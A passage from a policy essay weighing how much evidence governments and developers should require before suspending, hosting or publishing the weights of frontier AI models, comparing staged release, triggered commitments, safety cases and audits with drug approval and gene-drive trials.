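A government can end a suspension, so it needs less evidence for one than for a permanent ban, but it still needs some. The US government acted on thin evidence when it ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and argues that such a standard would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the open Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. The company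 was defending its own product, but it made a fair point about the standard. An article in Lawfare, a law and policy publication, argues that the episode damaged AI users' trust around the world, and notes that the defence contractor Palantir responded by recommending open weights. Poorly justified suspensions could therefore push customers towards models that nobody can withdraw.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If governments adopted the scale, companies would know in advance what evidence could lead to a suspension.

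### What each procedure asks a developer to show

Developers and governments have four main procedures for deciding whether to widen access to a model.

| Procedure | Evidence it admits | Usual horizon | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Tests, plus records of use at each stage | Weeks or months per stage | The developer's, before each step |
| Triggered commitment | Results of capability tests | Days or weeks | Nobody's until a result crosses the threshold, then the developer's |
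| Safety case | Anything that supports the argument, including forecasts | As long as the claim requires | The developer's |
| Independent audit | The developer's records and the auditor's own tests | Weeks or months | The developer's, if release requires the auditor's approval |

In a *staged release*, the developer widens access in steps and uses the evidence from each step to decide whether to take the next. Thinking Machines Lab suggests three options before open weights: monitored access through a programming interface, hosted fine-tuning, and access for vetted defenders. Hosted fine-tuning is especially informative because it shows what customers do with a model they can alter, while the developer can still stop them. The company adds that the developer must move through the stages quickly enough for what defenders learn to remain relevant. Under the graded standard, publishing the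 weights should require much stronger evidence than any earlier step, because it is the only step the developer cannot reverse.

In a triggered commitment, a company promises to take certain precautions if a test reveals a certain ability. The evidence can be preliminary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that early signs its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level in hacking added urgency to the company's work on safeguards. The weakness of such a commitment is that the company can change it.

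In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge it had made in 2023 to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor quotes a board member who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

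In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund fear that the change makes unacceptably risky releases more likely, but they prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep. In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and an overall risk report every three to six months, though it still largely judges its own progress. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by May 26.

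Frequent policy changes are tolerable for a hosted model, because a company that relaxes its rules too far can tighten them and withdraw the model. For a weight release, relaxing one rule on the day of publication can cause permanent harm. A commitment about weights is therefore much more credible if someone outside the company can enforce it.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Some countries already require them from nuclear power and offshore oil companies. A safety case can cover long-term outcomes that tests cannot measure. For example, Anthropic recommends that all developers of systems with serious opportunities for sabotage make a "strong argument" that the systems will not irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Test results alone could not establish this, so the argument must include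 some reasoning about later years.

A developer that writes its own safety case can also decide that the case is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that people may differ greatly over what counts as a good case, and would prefer third parties to judge safety cases. Its own obligation to make such a case has become weaker. Williams and Freund note that the earlier policy committed Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" for safety when its models could automate the work of a junior researcher. The new version only recommends that the industry make a strong argument, and applies this recommendation at a higher level of ability.

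An independent audit lets someone other than the developer supply or check the evidence. Anthropic's February policy required outside review of a risk report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and was heavily redacted. After the Fable 5 episode, the company promised to expand government testers' early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Independent auditors may be hard to find because, according to Casper and colleagues, a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

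### Whether current rules single out published weights

Anthropic's policy addresses published weights only indirectly, through its treatment of theft. For AI that could help build weapons far deadlier than past pandemics, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the weights, even if stolen, would not make such a catastrophe significantly more likely. Publication gives the weights to far more people than theft would, so a developer that cannot make this argument for theft cannot make it for publication. OpenAI addressed publication more directly by testing what an attacker could do with the gpt-oss weights. Thinking Machines Lab treats publication as the last in a series of steps.

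The law tends to be more lenient towards published weights, or to make no distinction. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, however they release a model. A US export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of certain advanced closed models but excluded published ones, and the Trump administration later abandoned it. One reason for leniency is that outsiders can inspect open models, but none of these rules requires stronger evidence on the grounds that a release is permanent.

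Another article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews should cover open weights, and that governments would also have to ban models that fail. It quotes the objection that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication. That objection is a good argument against relying on a ban after publication, but it also shows why the review has to happen before the weights are published.

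American courts may limit how far such a review can go. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights are legally speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. If courts did treat weights as speech, the government would probably have to justify blocking publication. China is moving towards control for other reasons. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, describes proposed export controls that have raised fears about the supply of Chinese open models.

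### How regulators treat drugs and gene drives

Drug regulators already accept weaker evidence for some products because they can withdraw those products later. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the agency can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

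But withdrawal can take years. The agency approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Results from a larger trial, reported in 2019, showed that it did not work, but the manufacturer contested the agency's attempt to withdraw it, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. This matches the late withdrawal in the release example, so the agency should have required stronger initial evidence than it would need if it could withdraw the drug promptly. In 2022 Congress made withdrawal easier and let the agency require that the confirming trial be under way before approval.

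A developer can disable a hosted model much faster, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But generally nobody has to run a follow-up study of a hosted model, so its developer may never learn that it should withdraw the model. A regulator could copy this part of the drug system by making access conditional on a study with a fixed deadline. A study of a model with published weights could still be informative, but the regulator couldn't withdraw the model.

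Gene drives resemble published weights more closely. A gene drive is a genetic change that organisms pass on to more than the usual half of their offspring, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release. Researchers hope to use drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. World Health Organization guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes sets out a sequence of laboratory studies, confined trials, staged open releases and long-term monitoring. Most of the evidence for a self-sustaining drive has to come before the first open release, because the insects can breed and cross borders.

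Researchers can first release something similar that does not persist. In 2019 the research project Target Malaria released genetically modified male mosquitoes in Burkina Faso that were sterile and carried no gene drive. This let the team practise releasing and tracking insects and working with the local community, although it couldn't show how a gene drive would spread. Hosting a model before publishing its weights is similarly useful as practice, but it can't show how the weights would spread once published. The comparison is less helpful at the next stage, because biologists can choose an isolated island for an early gene drive release, while developers have no equivalent way to contain published weights.

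The mosquito example also shows that caution can do harm. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if a gene drive would work safely, every extra year of testing allows deaths it could have prevented. A long sequence of tests is justified only if each test could still change the decision.

### What a strict standard could get wrong

Gradual release has its own dangers. In Fortune (2025), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, warned that gradual release may expose the world to harmful abilities before developers have fully dealt with them. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that some effects appear only after long and wide use, so gradual release may also fail to reveal slow harms.

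Staged release cannot solve this problem, but hosting the model still limits the loss, because the developer can withdraw it even in its tenth year. While the model is hosted, researchers can also compare people who have access with people who do not. Both advantages shrink as institutions come to depend on the model, so the developer should plan early for how customers would manage without it.

For slow harms, a strict standard could become a permanent ban. In the earlier example, the hazard has even odds of being real and, if real, a 5% chance per year of causing serious harm. If a clean record were the only evidence, it would take about three and a half years to bring the probability that the hazard is real below the 45% limit for a withdrawable release, and about 48 years to reach the 8% limit for publication.

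A developer can also meet the standard by reducing the loss. If better defences cut *L* from 60 to 20, the limit rises from 8% to 20% without any new evidence about the model. Thinking Machines Lab similarly argues that a model held back today can become less risky as its surroundings change. A release also adds less loss when equally capable models are already public, but relying on that alone permits the series of small steps described earlier. To keep a refusal from becoming permanent through neglect, a regulator could set a review date and say in advance what evidence would change the decision.

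A strict standard for releasing weights could also leave too much power with the companies and governments that control hosted models. The July letter supporting open weights argued that they keep the gains of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands", according to Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. In a separate letter that month, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that denying start-ups access to open models would entrench incumbents. Many signatories profit from open models, but the Fable 5 suspension supports their concern. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the government acted through an unpublished letter, and that France's President Macron warned about what would happen if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight.

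Better procedures would reduce this danger. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. A strict standard also doesn't need to apply to every open model, since most are much less capable than frontier models and would pass easily.

The remaining cost of concentrated power belongs in the calculation. If withholding the weights for one period does society a further harm of *k*, publishing now is better than waiting when

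*p* < (5 + *k*) / 65.

If *k* is 5, the limit rises from 8% to 15%. It reaches 45%, the limit for a release that can be withdrawn, only when *k* is about 25, or five times the gain from a benign model in one period. A delay of a few months is unlikely to do that much harm, because comparable open models usually follow, but a rule that kept the best models in a few hands for decades might.
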